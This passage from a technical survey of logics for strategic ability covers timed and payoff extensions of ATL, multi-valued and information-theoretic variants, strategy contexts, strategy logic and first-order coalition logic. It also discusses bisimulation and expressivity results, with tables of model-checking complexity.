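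ATL ignores how long moves take, so deadlines add expressivity if moves have different durations. Suppose that returning from s2 to s0 takes 4 minutes and each move from s0 takes 3. Then a and b together can get from s2 to s1 within 7 minutes but not within 6. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) studies timed ATL, which has such deadlines. In timed ATL, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U_I ψ) means that C has a strategy under which every play reaches ψ at some time in the interval I, with φ true until then. The paper also introduces a richer logic, strategic timed CTL, in which time may be continuous.

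In strategic timed CTL, a formula can also require that *some* play allowed by the strategy meet a goal. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(∃Fp ∧ ∃G¬p) means that a has a single strategy that leaves both "eventually p" and "never p" possible. Arias and colleagues prove that timed ATL cannot express this. The example of the two robots at the gate shows why, because if the gate starts closed and moves only once, the formula is true when delegation works and false when it is broken, but the alpha powers are the same in both cases. The added expressiveness does not depend on time, since the untimed version, strategic CTL, is already more expressive than ATL.

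The table gives the complexity of model checking, measured in the size of the model:

| Logic | Perfect information, no memory | Perfect information, recall | Partial information, no memory | Partial information, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | P | P | Δ₂ᴾ | undecidable |
| strategic CTL | Δ₂ᴾ | EXPTIME | Δ₂ᴾ | undecidable |
| timed ATL, discrete time | P | P | between Δ₂ᴾ and PSPACE | undecidable |
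| strategic timed CTL, continuous time | PSPACE | undecidable | PSPACE | undecidable |

For memoryless agents, an algorithm can again guess a strategy and check it, here with an ordinary model checker for timed CTL. That check already needs PSPACE, so adding strategies does not raise the complexity class. The paper has results on model checking and expressivity but not on axioms.

### Payoffs

*How to Be Both Rich and Happy* (Bulling and Goranko 2013) adds payoffs to *ATL\**. Each combination of actions gives every agent a positive or negative payoff, and the model keeps running totals. The resulting logic, *QATL\**, evaluates formulas at a state together with these totals. The condition v_a > k is true if agent a's total exceeds k, and a formula can also compare the value of a whole play, such as a long-run average, with a constant. The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ works as in *ATL\**. Unlike resource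 budgets, payoffs alone don't restrict actions, but the model may add *guards*, which make an action available only if the agent's total meets some condition.

In one example, two players each receive 2 and stay at the same state whenever both cooperate. Starting from 0, they need 51 rounds for both totals to exceed 100. At another state, each player loses 1 per round until their actions match. They arrive there with totals of 5 and −2, so after five rounds without a match the first player's total is 0, and a guard then allows that player only to cooperate. If the second player can observe or remember that total, it can cooperate in the same round, and both leave that state.

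Payoffs make the logic more expressive, because two models can differ only in their payoffs. They also make model checking undecidable, even with two agents and no nested ability operators, if the coalition has perfect recall and its opponents have no memory. As in the proofs about resources, the totals serve as counters, which guards or formulas can test for zero. If payoffs are never negative and agents have perfect information, model checking is decidable for the simpler language QATL. The totals then never fall, so each comparison with a constant eventually stops changing, and the remaining problem is ATL model checking. Bulling and Goranko give no axiom system.

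### Degrees of truth

Success can also come in degrees that are not numbers. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) take truth values from a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two values have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. For each strategy of C, we take the greatest lower bound of the values of the goal ψ over all plays that the strategy allows. The value of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is the least upper bound of these bounds over all of C's strategies.

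Suppose the values, from lowest to highest, are "not at all", "little", "much" and "highly". One strategy may lead to "little" or "much", and another to "not at all" or "highly". The first guarantees at least "little" and the second only "not at all", so the ability has the value "little".

When truth values are not linearly ordered, a formula's value may not be the best level that can be guaranteed. In the paper's main example, drones measure pollution with their own sensors and with sensors on the ground. Suppose a drone can fly north, where only its own sensor will report pollution, or east, where only the ground sensor will. The least upper bound of these two values is full truth, so the formula for "the drone can reach a polluted place" is fully true, even though there is no route on which both sensors report pollution.

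With only the values "true" and "false", the logic agrees with *ATL\**. For a larger finite lattice in which least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds distribute over each other, Jamroga and colleagues reduce model checking to the two-valued case. For each value ℓ, other than the lowest, that is not the least upper bound of smaller values, they replace every value in the model with "true" if it is at least ℓ and "false" otherwise, then run an ordinary model checker. The answer is the least upper bound of the ℓ for which the checker returns "true". The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of truth values.

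The full language has an implication φ→ψ, which is true if the value of φ is at most that of ψ and false otherwise. The simple reduction does not cover all formulas with implication, but a second reduction, which depends on the model, covers them all. If there is a proposition "p is at least ℓ" for every p and ℓ, we can also translate the formula itself. The implication then means that, for every ℓ, if φ is at least ℓ, so is ψ. With these propositions, many-valued truth shortens formulas without adding expressivity.

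### Bits of uncertainty

Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023), in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, measure how much an agent does not know. The formula H_a^{≥m} β, where β is a finite set of formulas, is true at a state if

log₂(the number of combinations of truth values for β that a considers possible) ≥ m.

The logic ATLH extends ATL with the Hartley measure of uncertainty, expressed in bits, for memoryless agents with partial information.

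Suppose a voter votes on proposals A and B, and a coercer wants to learn the votes. If all four combinations remain possible, the coercer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If the coercer learns only that the two votes were the same, two combinations remain, which is 1 bit. In both cases the coercer knows neither vote, but the second case is less secure. A voter who can vote and leave the coercer with 2 bits satisfies

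⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F(voted ∧ H_coercer^{≥2}{A, B}).

The measure counts possibilities and ignores how likely they are. A coercer who gives one combination a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1% still has 2 bits of uncertainty by this measure. The Shannon entropy, which weighs possibilities by their probability, would be about 0.24 bits.

The new operator cannot express anything that ATL with ordinary knowledge operators (ATLK) cannot. "Agent a knows φ" is equivalent to φ ∧ H_a^{=0}{φ}. Conversely, an agent has exactly log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty about A and B when it can rule out exactly one of the four combinations of truth values, and ATLK can express this by listing the four cases.

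Such lists can become very long. Tabatabaei and Jamroga prove that ATLH is exponentially more succinct than ATLK. For every n, some property can be expressed by an ATLH formula of length proportional to n, but only by ATLK formulas of length at least 2ⁿ. Model checking is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for both logics, so using the shorter formula can save exponential time. Adding the translations as axioms would turn any complete system for ATLK into one for ATLH.

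### Limits on computing effort

A strategy may exist and still take too long to compute. In *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, Dima and Jamroga (2023) represent strategies as Turing machines that read a description of the game and what the agent has observed so far, then output an action. They consider a family of games of growing size and ask whether the machine's running time can stay within a given complexity class.

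In their example, a coffee machine serves n cups. Alice and then Bob make n choices in total about whether to request sugar. If there are m requests, Bob's coffee is sweet exactly when the mth Fibonacci number is odd. At least one of any two consecutive Fibonacci numbers is odd, so Bob can ensure his coffee is sweet by waiting until the last choice and requesting sugar only if the current Fibonacci number is even. The obvious recursive calculation of this number takes exponential time, but storing intermediate results makes it linear. Bob can also avoid calculating it, since it is even exactly when the number of requests so far is a multiple of 3.

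Dima and Jamroga distinguish *uniform* ability, where one machine must win every game in a family of games, from *adaptive* ability, where each game may have its own machine within a common time bound. They illustrate the difference with games on logical formulas made of clauses, such as (x or not y) and (not x or z). A refuter secretly picks a clause, and a verifier then chooses truth values for the variables one by one, trying to make that clause true. The verifier can guarantee a win exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true.

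For the family of all satisfiable formulas, a single machine can find a satisfying assignment by trying every possibility, which takes exponential time. If a single polynomial-time machine could always win, it could be used to test satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Adaptive ability allows a different machine for each game, so each machine can have a satisfying assignment built in, and polynomial time is enough.

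Limiting the time a strategy can take to choose actions adds no operator to the language but changes which strategies count. The limit makes little difference in a single finite game where everyone knows the current state, because finite memory is enough for any *ATL\** goal without nested ability operators, and a machine with finite memory can choose each action in time proportional to the length of the history. The limit matters for families of games, or where partial information can make infinite memory necessary.

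Checking these abilities is undecidable even for a single agent with only one possible action. The games in the family can reproduce longer and longer parts of a Turing machine's run, and the agent can avoid the halting state in all of them exactly when the machine never halts. The problem is undecidable even for one fixed game, with a coalition of two agents and a polynomial time bound. This second proof adapts Dima and Ţiplea's game about a Turing machine's tape.

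## What the extended languages can say and tell apart

One language is at least as expressive as another if every formula of the second has an equivalent in the first. The usual proof is a translation. For example, quantified coalition logic has formulas meaning that *some* coalition with a given property, such as having at least three members, can force φ. Each is equivalent to a disjunction of formulas ⟨C⟩φ, one for each coalition with the property. Quantified coalition logic is therefore no more expressive than coalition logic, although its formulas can be exponentially shorter, as Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025) note in *First-Order Coalition Logic*.

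To prove that a language cannot express a property, we need two models that satisfy the same formulas of the language, only one of which has the property. Failing to find a translation is not enough, because one may still exist. Bisimulation is the standard way to show that two models satisfy the same formulas.

### Bisimulation for coalition logic

In two versions of matching pennies, player 1 may decline, which gives a draw. In the second version, player 1 can also lay tails with insurance, which turns a defeat into a draw.

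| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 wins | 2 wins |
| **Player 1: tails** | 2 wins | 1 wins |
| **Player 1: decline** | draw | draw |
| **Player 1: insured tails (second version only)** | draw | 1 wins |

A *bisimulation* is a relation between the states of two models that meets three conditions whenever it relates s to s′:

- The same simple propositions are true at s and s′.
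- For every joint action of a coalition C at s, C has a joint action at s′ such that every next state it leaves open is related to some next state that the action at s leaves open.
- The second condition also holds with the two models exchanged.

We relate the two starting states to each other, and each result to the same result in the other version. Only the insured bet needs checking. If player 1 uses it alone, the result can be "draw" or "1 wins". In the first version, player 1 can match this by declining, which leaves only "draw". Together, the two players can reach any of the three results in either version. The starting states are therefore bisimilar.

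Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of coalition logic. Suppose s and s′ are bisimilar, and ⟨C⟩φ is true at s because of some joint action by C. The matching action at s′ leads only to states related to ones where φ is true, so if the relation preserves φ, then ⟨C⟩φ is true at s′ too. We can extend the argument to ATL and ATL\* by matching a strategy move by move.

Conversely, states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar if every state has only finitely many possible next states. Suppose s and s′ satisfy the same formulas, but C has a joint action α at s that no joint action of C at s′ matches. Then each joint action of C at s′ leaves open some state t′ that differs in at least one formula from every state t that α leaves open. For each t, some formula is true at t and false at t′, so the disjunction of these formulas is true at every t and false at t′. Let χ be the conjunction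 of these disjunctions, one for each such t′. Then ⟨C⟩χ is true at s and false at s′, a contradiction. A result that equates bisimilarity with satisfying the same formulas is called a Hennessy–Milner theorem.

### Three things ATL cannot express

No formula of ATL or ATL\* distinguishes the two versions of the game, but they differ in three ways.

*Reaching two goals with the same strategy.* Let w₁ mean that player 1 has won, and w₂ that player 2 has won. The formula ⟨1⟩¬w₂ ∧ ⟨{1,2}⟩w₁ is true in both versions, which means that player 1 can avoid defeat without help and can win with player 2's help. In the second version player 1 can use the insured bet for both goals, but in the first player 1 has to decline to avoid defeat and bet to win.

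*Keeping a strategy in force while others respond.* With the insured bet, player 1 lets player 2 choose between a draw and a win for player 1, which no action in the first version does. Nesting ATL's ability operators cannot express this, because each operator discards the strategies chosen before it. The outer operator in ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(⟨⟨2⟩⟩Xp ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩Xq) therefore has no effect, as Laroussinie and Markey (2014) point out in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*. Socially friendly coalition logic can express both of these properties for a single move.

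*Having a Nash equilibrium.* ATL\* cannot express that a Nash equilibrium exists, because the second version has one and the first does not. Suppose each player cares only about winning. In the second version, the insured bet against tails is an equilibrium, since player 1 wins and player 2 can change the result only to a draw. In the first version, if either player wins, the other could have won by changing coins, and if they draw, player 1 could have won by matching player 2's coin.

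### Holding agents to their strategies

ATL with strategy contexts keeps earlier choices in force. Its formulas are true or false relative to a *context*, which records the strategies chosen so far. The formula ⟨·C·⟩ψ means that C has a joint strategy that, together with the other agents' recorded strategies, guarantees ψ. We evaluate ψ in the context updated with C's new strategies, which replace any earlier ones its members had.

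The formula ⟨·1·⟩(⟨·∅·⟩X¬w₂ ∧ ⟨·2·⟩Xw₁) is true only in the second version of the game. It means player 1 has a strategy that prevents defeat and allows player 2 to let player 1 win. Laroussinie and Markey also give the example of a server that controls access to a shared resource. The server needs a single strategy under which two clients never use the resource at the same time and each client can always eventually get access. Each client has to cooperate with the server, but perhaps not with the other clients.

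In this logic, the restricted syntax of ATL is as expressive as the full syntax of ATL\*. Once every agent has a strategy, only one play is possible, so we can put ⟨·∅·⟩ in front of each temporal operator without changing the meaning. Laroussinie and Markey use this to translate all combinations of temporal operators into the restricted syntax.

*Strategy logic* gives strategies names. The quantifiers ∃x and ∀x range over strategies, and (a,x)φ means that φ is true when agent a uses strategy x. For two players with goals ψ₁ and ψ₂, the existence of a Nash equilibrium is

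∃x ∃y (1,x)(2,y) [((∃z (1,z)ψ₁) → ψ₁) ∧ ((∃z (2,z)ψ₂) → ψ₂)].

The first part assigns x to player 1 and y to player 2. The rest means that if either player could reach their goal by switching to some strategy z while the other keeps theirs, they already reach it. In the second version of the game, this condition holds when x is the insured bet and y is tails. Strategy logic can also assign one strategy to two agents, as in (1,x)(2,x).

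Sebastian Enqvist and Valentin Goranko's temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments needs no names, because one joint strategy must serve all the coalitions' goals at once. For example, we can assign the goal X¬w₂ to player 1 and the goal Xw₁ to both players together. Again, only the second version satisfies this.

The same formula also expresses that there is an equilibrium in which player 1 wins. A losing player cannot gain by deviating if and only if the other players' strategies guarantee that player's defeat. For goals about the next state, we can therefore express the existence of an equilibrium as a disjunction with one goal assignment for each possible set of winners. In each assignment, the grand coalition must guarantee the winners' goals, and for each loser, the other players must guarantee that the loser's goal fails. The formula is long, because n players have 2ⁿ possible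 sets of winners, but the logic is decidable, unlike strategy logic.

### Strategies as labels, and what they cost

To check formulas with strategy contexts, Laroussinie and Markey translate them into quantified CTL (QCTL). CTL is an older logic without agents, with operators for "on every play" and "on some play". QCTL adds the quantifier ∃p, and a formula ∃p φ is true if some choice of where p holds makes φ true. In the version used here, p can be true after one history and false after another that ends in the same state.

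A strategy is then just a labelling of histories with actions. The formula ⟨·C·⟩ψ becomes the claim that there are labels such that:

1. every history carries exactly one available action for each member of C;
2. a further label, *out*, marks exactly the histories that these strategies and the ones in the context allow;
3. ψ holds on every play that carries *out* throughout.

A translation in the other direction adds a player for each quantified proposition, and that player's strategy decides where the proposition is true. Model checking is therefore about equally hard for both logics. For formulas with k nested strategy operators, not counting some trivial ones, it is complete for k-EXPTIME, where the time bound is a tower of k exponentials. No fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas, and the full problem is complete for the class Tower. Laroussinie and Markey show that the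 method also works for strategy logic.

Nicolas Troquard and Dirk Walther proved that satisfiability is undecidable, using the modal logic S5ⁿ, whose possible worlds are lists of n coordinates. In this logic, ◇ᵢφ is true at a list if we can make φ true by changing at most the ith coordinate. If we read each list as a joint action by n agents, ◇ᵢ becomes ⟨·i·⟩, because agent i may change its action while the others keep theirs, and p becomes ⟨·∅·⟩Xp. Satisfiability for S5ⁿ is undecidable when n is at least 3, so it is undecidable here too, even for formulas about a single move.

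In turn-based games, one agent decides at each state, so a strategy only has to pick a next state after each history. QCTL can express this without a list of actions and transitions. The translation therefore no longer depends on a particular model, so it also works for satisfiability, which is decidable for QCTL.

| Strategies and games | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| perfect recall, all concurrent games | Tower-complete | undecidable |
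| perfect recall, turn-based games | Tower-complete | Tower-complete |
| memoryless strategies | PSPACE-complete | undecidable, even for turn-based games |

Satisfiability with perfect recall is also decidable if we fix finite sets of agents and actions in advance.

Restricting strategies to memoryless ones changes which models the logic can distinguish. If we replace a state with several copies, the new model is bisimilar to the old one, but a memoryless agent can now act differently at each copy. Laroussinie and Markey give two bisimilar one-player games that their logic distinguishes with memoryless strategies but not with recall. For example, an agent may need to stay for one move at a state where p is false and then go to a state where p is true. Without memory, it can do this only if it can move to a copy of the state instead of staying.

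### Quantifying over actions

Catta and colleagues restrict strategy logic to single moves. In first-order coalition logic, ((t₁, …, tₙ))φ means that φ is true after agents 1 to n perform the actions t₁ to tₙ. Each tᵢ is a variable or the name of an action, and ∀x and ∃x range over actions. With two agents, ⟨1⟩φ becomes ∃x∀y((x,y))φ. Other orders of quantifiers are possible too. For example,

∀x∃y∀z((x,y,z))win

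means that for every action of a defender, an attacker has a response that wins whatever the environment does. Socially friendly coalition logic and several related languages also translate into first-order coalition logic.

Using the same variable twice makes the language even more expressive. Suppose two agents each choose a or b. In one game, the state changes if their choices match, and in the other, it changes if they differ. The games are bisimilar because in both, neither agent can determine the next state alone, but together they can reach either state. But if p is true only at the starting state, ∃x((x,x))¬p is true only in the first game. Catta and colleagues suggest an application to protocols for exchanging assets, where an attacker may pose as an honest participant by performing the same actions.

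The axiom system consists of propositional logic and four axioms, where t stands for a list of actions:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (((t))φ ∧ ((t))ψ) ↔ ((t))(φ∧ψ) | Two statements are both true after t exactly when their conjunction is. |
| ¬((t))φ ↔ ((t))¬φ | Each joint action leads to exactly one next state. |
| ∀xφ → φ[u/x] | What is true for all actions is true for the action u. |
| ∀x((t))φ → ((t))∀xφ, if x is not in t | The same actions exist at every state. |

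The axiom system has three inference rules. One lets us infer ψ from φ and φ→ψ, another ((t))φ from a proof of φ, and the third introduces ∀x. According to Catta and colleagues, this was the first complete axiom system for any variant of strategy logic.

They state completeness for infinite sets of premises as well as for single formulas. Their proof may add actions that have no name in the original language, but their definition of a model gives every action a name. Under that definition, completeness fails for infinite sets. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on name all the actions of a single agent, the premises ((a₁))p, ((a₂))p, ((a₃))p and so on together imply ∀x((x))p. No finite subset of them does, so no finite proof can derive the conclusion. The claim holds if models may contain unnamed actions.

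Model checking is PSPACE-complete, and satisfiability is undecidable. Catta and colleagues prove undecidability with a tiling problem, but the argument from S5ⁿ also works, with ∃xᵢ in place of ◇ᵢ. Undecidability is compatible with a complete axiom system. An algorithm can list all proofs and so eventually recognize every unsatisfiable formula, but no algorithm can do the same for the satisfiable ones.

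The axiom system also exposed an error in a 2010 proof by Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi, which had seemed to show that strategy logic has no complete axiom system of this kind. The proof used only formulas about the next state, so it would also have ruled out the new system. Catta and colleagues found that the proof was incomplete, and Mogavero, Murano and Vardi agreed. Whether full strategy logic has such an axiom system was therefore open again in 2025. The researchers involved still expected that it has none, but thought that a proof would need formulas about more than the next move. Catta and colleagues also leave open how their logic compares with the fragment of strategy logic limited to next moves, and with STIT logics, another family of logics of agency.

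### Variables with values

In *Value Coalition Logic*, Wang (2026) changes the simple propositions of coalition logic and keeps its ability operator. Each state assigns each variable a value from that variable's finite list. If x is the agent that holds a resource, ⟨C⟩(x=1 ∨ x=2) means that coalition C can ensure that agent 1 or agent 2 holds it next.

Adding formulas x=c, which mean that variable x has value c, does not make coalition logic more expressive over models in which every variable has exactly one value, because we can replace each such formula with an ordinary proposition. This translation also gives a complete axiom system, which extends the axioms of coalition logic with the requirement that every variable has exactly one of its possible values.

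We can study a coalition's power over one variable at a time. In ordinary matching pennies, for example, player 1 controls the face of the first coin but not whether the coins match. For a variable x, Wang treats states with the same value of x as a single outcome, which turns each one-move game into a smaller game whose outcomes are the values of x. Wang proves that the sets of values a coalition can force are exactly its alpha powers in this smaller game.

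These separate games do not determine which combinations of values a coalition can force. Suppose one agent can set x and y to 0 or 1 independently, and another must give both the same value. Each can force either value of x and either value of y, but only the first can force x=0 ∧ y=1. The logic has no temporal operators, partial information or quantifiers over values.

### Fixpoints and knowledge

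With perfect information, the mu-calculus can express everything that ATL can. It has operators for the next state and for the smallest and largest solutions of equations, so it can state the fixpoint laws directly. With partial information, the natural candidate is the epistemic mu-calculus, which adds the knowledge operators K_i.

For an agent *a* with perfect recall of its observations and actions, the epistemic mu-calculus can express "*a* knows how to keep φ true forever", because "always" still satisfies a fixpoint law for such agents. The formula describes the largest set Z of histories after which *a* knows φ and has an action that *a* knows will always lead to another history in Z.

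However, no formula of the epistemic mu-calculus is equivalent to the "eventually" formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp when agents have perfect recall and must use uniform strategies, as Dima, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) prove in *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus*. Showing that a fixpoint law fails would not be enough to prove this, because a less obvious formula might still work. The proof first shows that the epistemic mu-calculus is as expressive as *jumping automata*, which move through the tree of histories and can jump from one history to another that looks the same to an agent. It then shows that any such automaton that accepts all the trees in which a has a uniform strategy for reaching p also accepts a tree in which only a non-uniform strategy works.

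Conversely, the mu-calculus can express that p is true after every even number of moves on all plays, and ATL cannot, so neither language includes the other.

If agents have only bounded memory, the knowledge operators add no expressivity to the mu-calculus. Each jump then depends only on a finite amount of information about the history, so an ordinary automaton that can move both ways in the tree can replace the jump by moving back up and then down another branch. Dima and colleagues also show that satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete in this case.

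### Bisimulation with partial information

Because strategies must now be uniform, a bisimulation can no longer match actions one state at a time. Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, match whole strategies instead. They fix a coalition C of memoryless agents. The *neighbourhood* of a state consists of all the states that a chain of confusions by C's members can reach from it. Whenever the relation connects q to q′, four conditions must hold:

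1. The same simple propositions are true at q and q′.
2. If a member of C cannot tell q′ from r′, that member cannot tell q from some state r related to r′.
3. A fixed translation turns every uniform strategy of C on the neighbourhood of q into one on the neighbourhood of q′. For any related states r and r′ in these neighbourhoods, every state that can follow r′ under the new strategy is related to one that can follow r under the old one.
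4. All the states related to q′ lie in the same neighbourhood.

A bisimulation also requires the conditions to hold with the models exchanged. Bisimilar states then satisfy the same ATL\* formulas in which C is the only coalition, for both objective and subjective ability.

The result was false under an earlier version of the definition, which lacked the fourth condition. The counterexample consists of two games that are bisimilar under the first three conditions. In one game, an agent passes twice through the same pair of states, which it cannot tell apart. To be sure of reaching its goal, it must act differently on the second visit, which a memoryless agent cannot do. In the other game, the second visit is to copies of the two states that the agent can distinguish from the originals, so it can succeed.

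Bisimulation is useful in practice even without a converse. Belardinelli and colleagues used it to simplify models of ThreeBallot, a paper voting protocol without cryptography. They could then check models with two candidates and five voters, whereas earlier work with another method had covered at most three voters. However, they had to find the simplified models and the bisimulations by hand.

### When formulas and bisimulation agree

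The converse fails for both kinds of ability. In the example of the safe that locks after a wrong digit, let agent a be the only member of C. With objective ability, s0 satisfies the same formulas about a as it would in a model without s1, since a's objective abilities at s0 depend only on what can follow from s0. But no bisimulation relates s0 in the two models, because the second condition would also require s1 to be related to the only starting state of the smaller model. This is impossible because typing 0 always opens the safe from that starting state, while no single digit opens it from both s0 and s1.

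With subjective ability, formulas do depend on which states agents confuse, but each ability operator only requires a strategy to work at every state that *some member* of the coalition confuses with the actual one. The bisimulation instead matches strategies over entire chains of confusions. Belardinelli and colleagues describe two games with four starting states each. In the first, a single joint strategy succeeds from all four states. In the second, each state has a joint strategy that succeeds from it and from the states directly confused with it, but no strategy succeeds from all four. The games satisfy the same formulas about the two agents together but are not bisimilar.

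This suggests requiring C's strategy to work throughout the neighbourhood, so that it is common knowledge in C that the strategy works. Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020) prove a Hennessy–Milner theorem for this semantics in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*. The theorem applies to finite games under these conditions:

- Agents have perfect recall and remember their own actions.
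- The bisimulation relates histories instead of states.
- Formulas mention only one coalition, C.
- The language includes the operator "yesterday", which refers to what was true one move earlier.

The proof uses a game between two teams. The spoilers try to show that two histories are not bisimilar, and the duplicators try to match everything the spoilers choose. Each team has one player with partial information, who chooses strategies for whole neighbourhoods, and one with perfect information, who chooses individual histories. One team always has a winning strategy, and if it is the spoilers, their strategy yields a formula that distinguishes the two histories.

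"Yesterday" is needed because C's strategy may start from several states where different propositions are true. The distinguishing formula therefore has to express conditions such as "if p was true before the move, q is true after it". Belardinelli and colleagues suspect that ATL\* may not need the operator, because it can combine statements about the present and the next state directly, but they do not prove this.

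| Information and ability | Bisimilar implies same formulas | Same formulas imply bisimilar | Checking bisimilarity of finite games |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect information | yes | yes | polynomial time for a fixed coalition |
| partial, no memory, objective or subjective | yes | no | NP-hard, and in Σ₅ᴾ |
| partial, recall, objective or subjective | yes | no | undecidable |
| partial, recall, common knowledge, with "yesterday" | yes | yes | undecidable |

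Σ₅ᴾ is a class between NP and PSPACE, defined with five alternating blocks of quantifiers. The exact complexity in the second row is open. For agents with recall, the undecidability proof adapts Dima and Ţiplea's game about a Turing machine. It compares that game with a small fixed one in which two agents can avoid an error forever by always choosing "ok". The two games are bisimilar exactly when the machine never halts. So even where bisimilarity coincides with satisfying the same formulas, no algorithm can decide for every pair of finite games whether they are bisimilar or whether they satisfy the same formulas.
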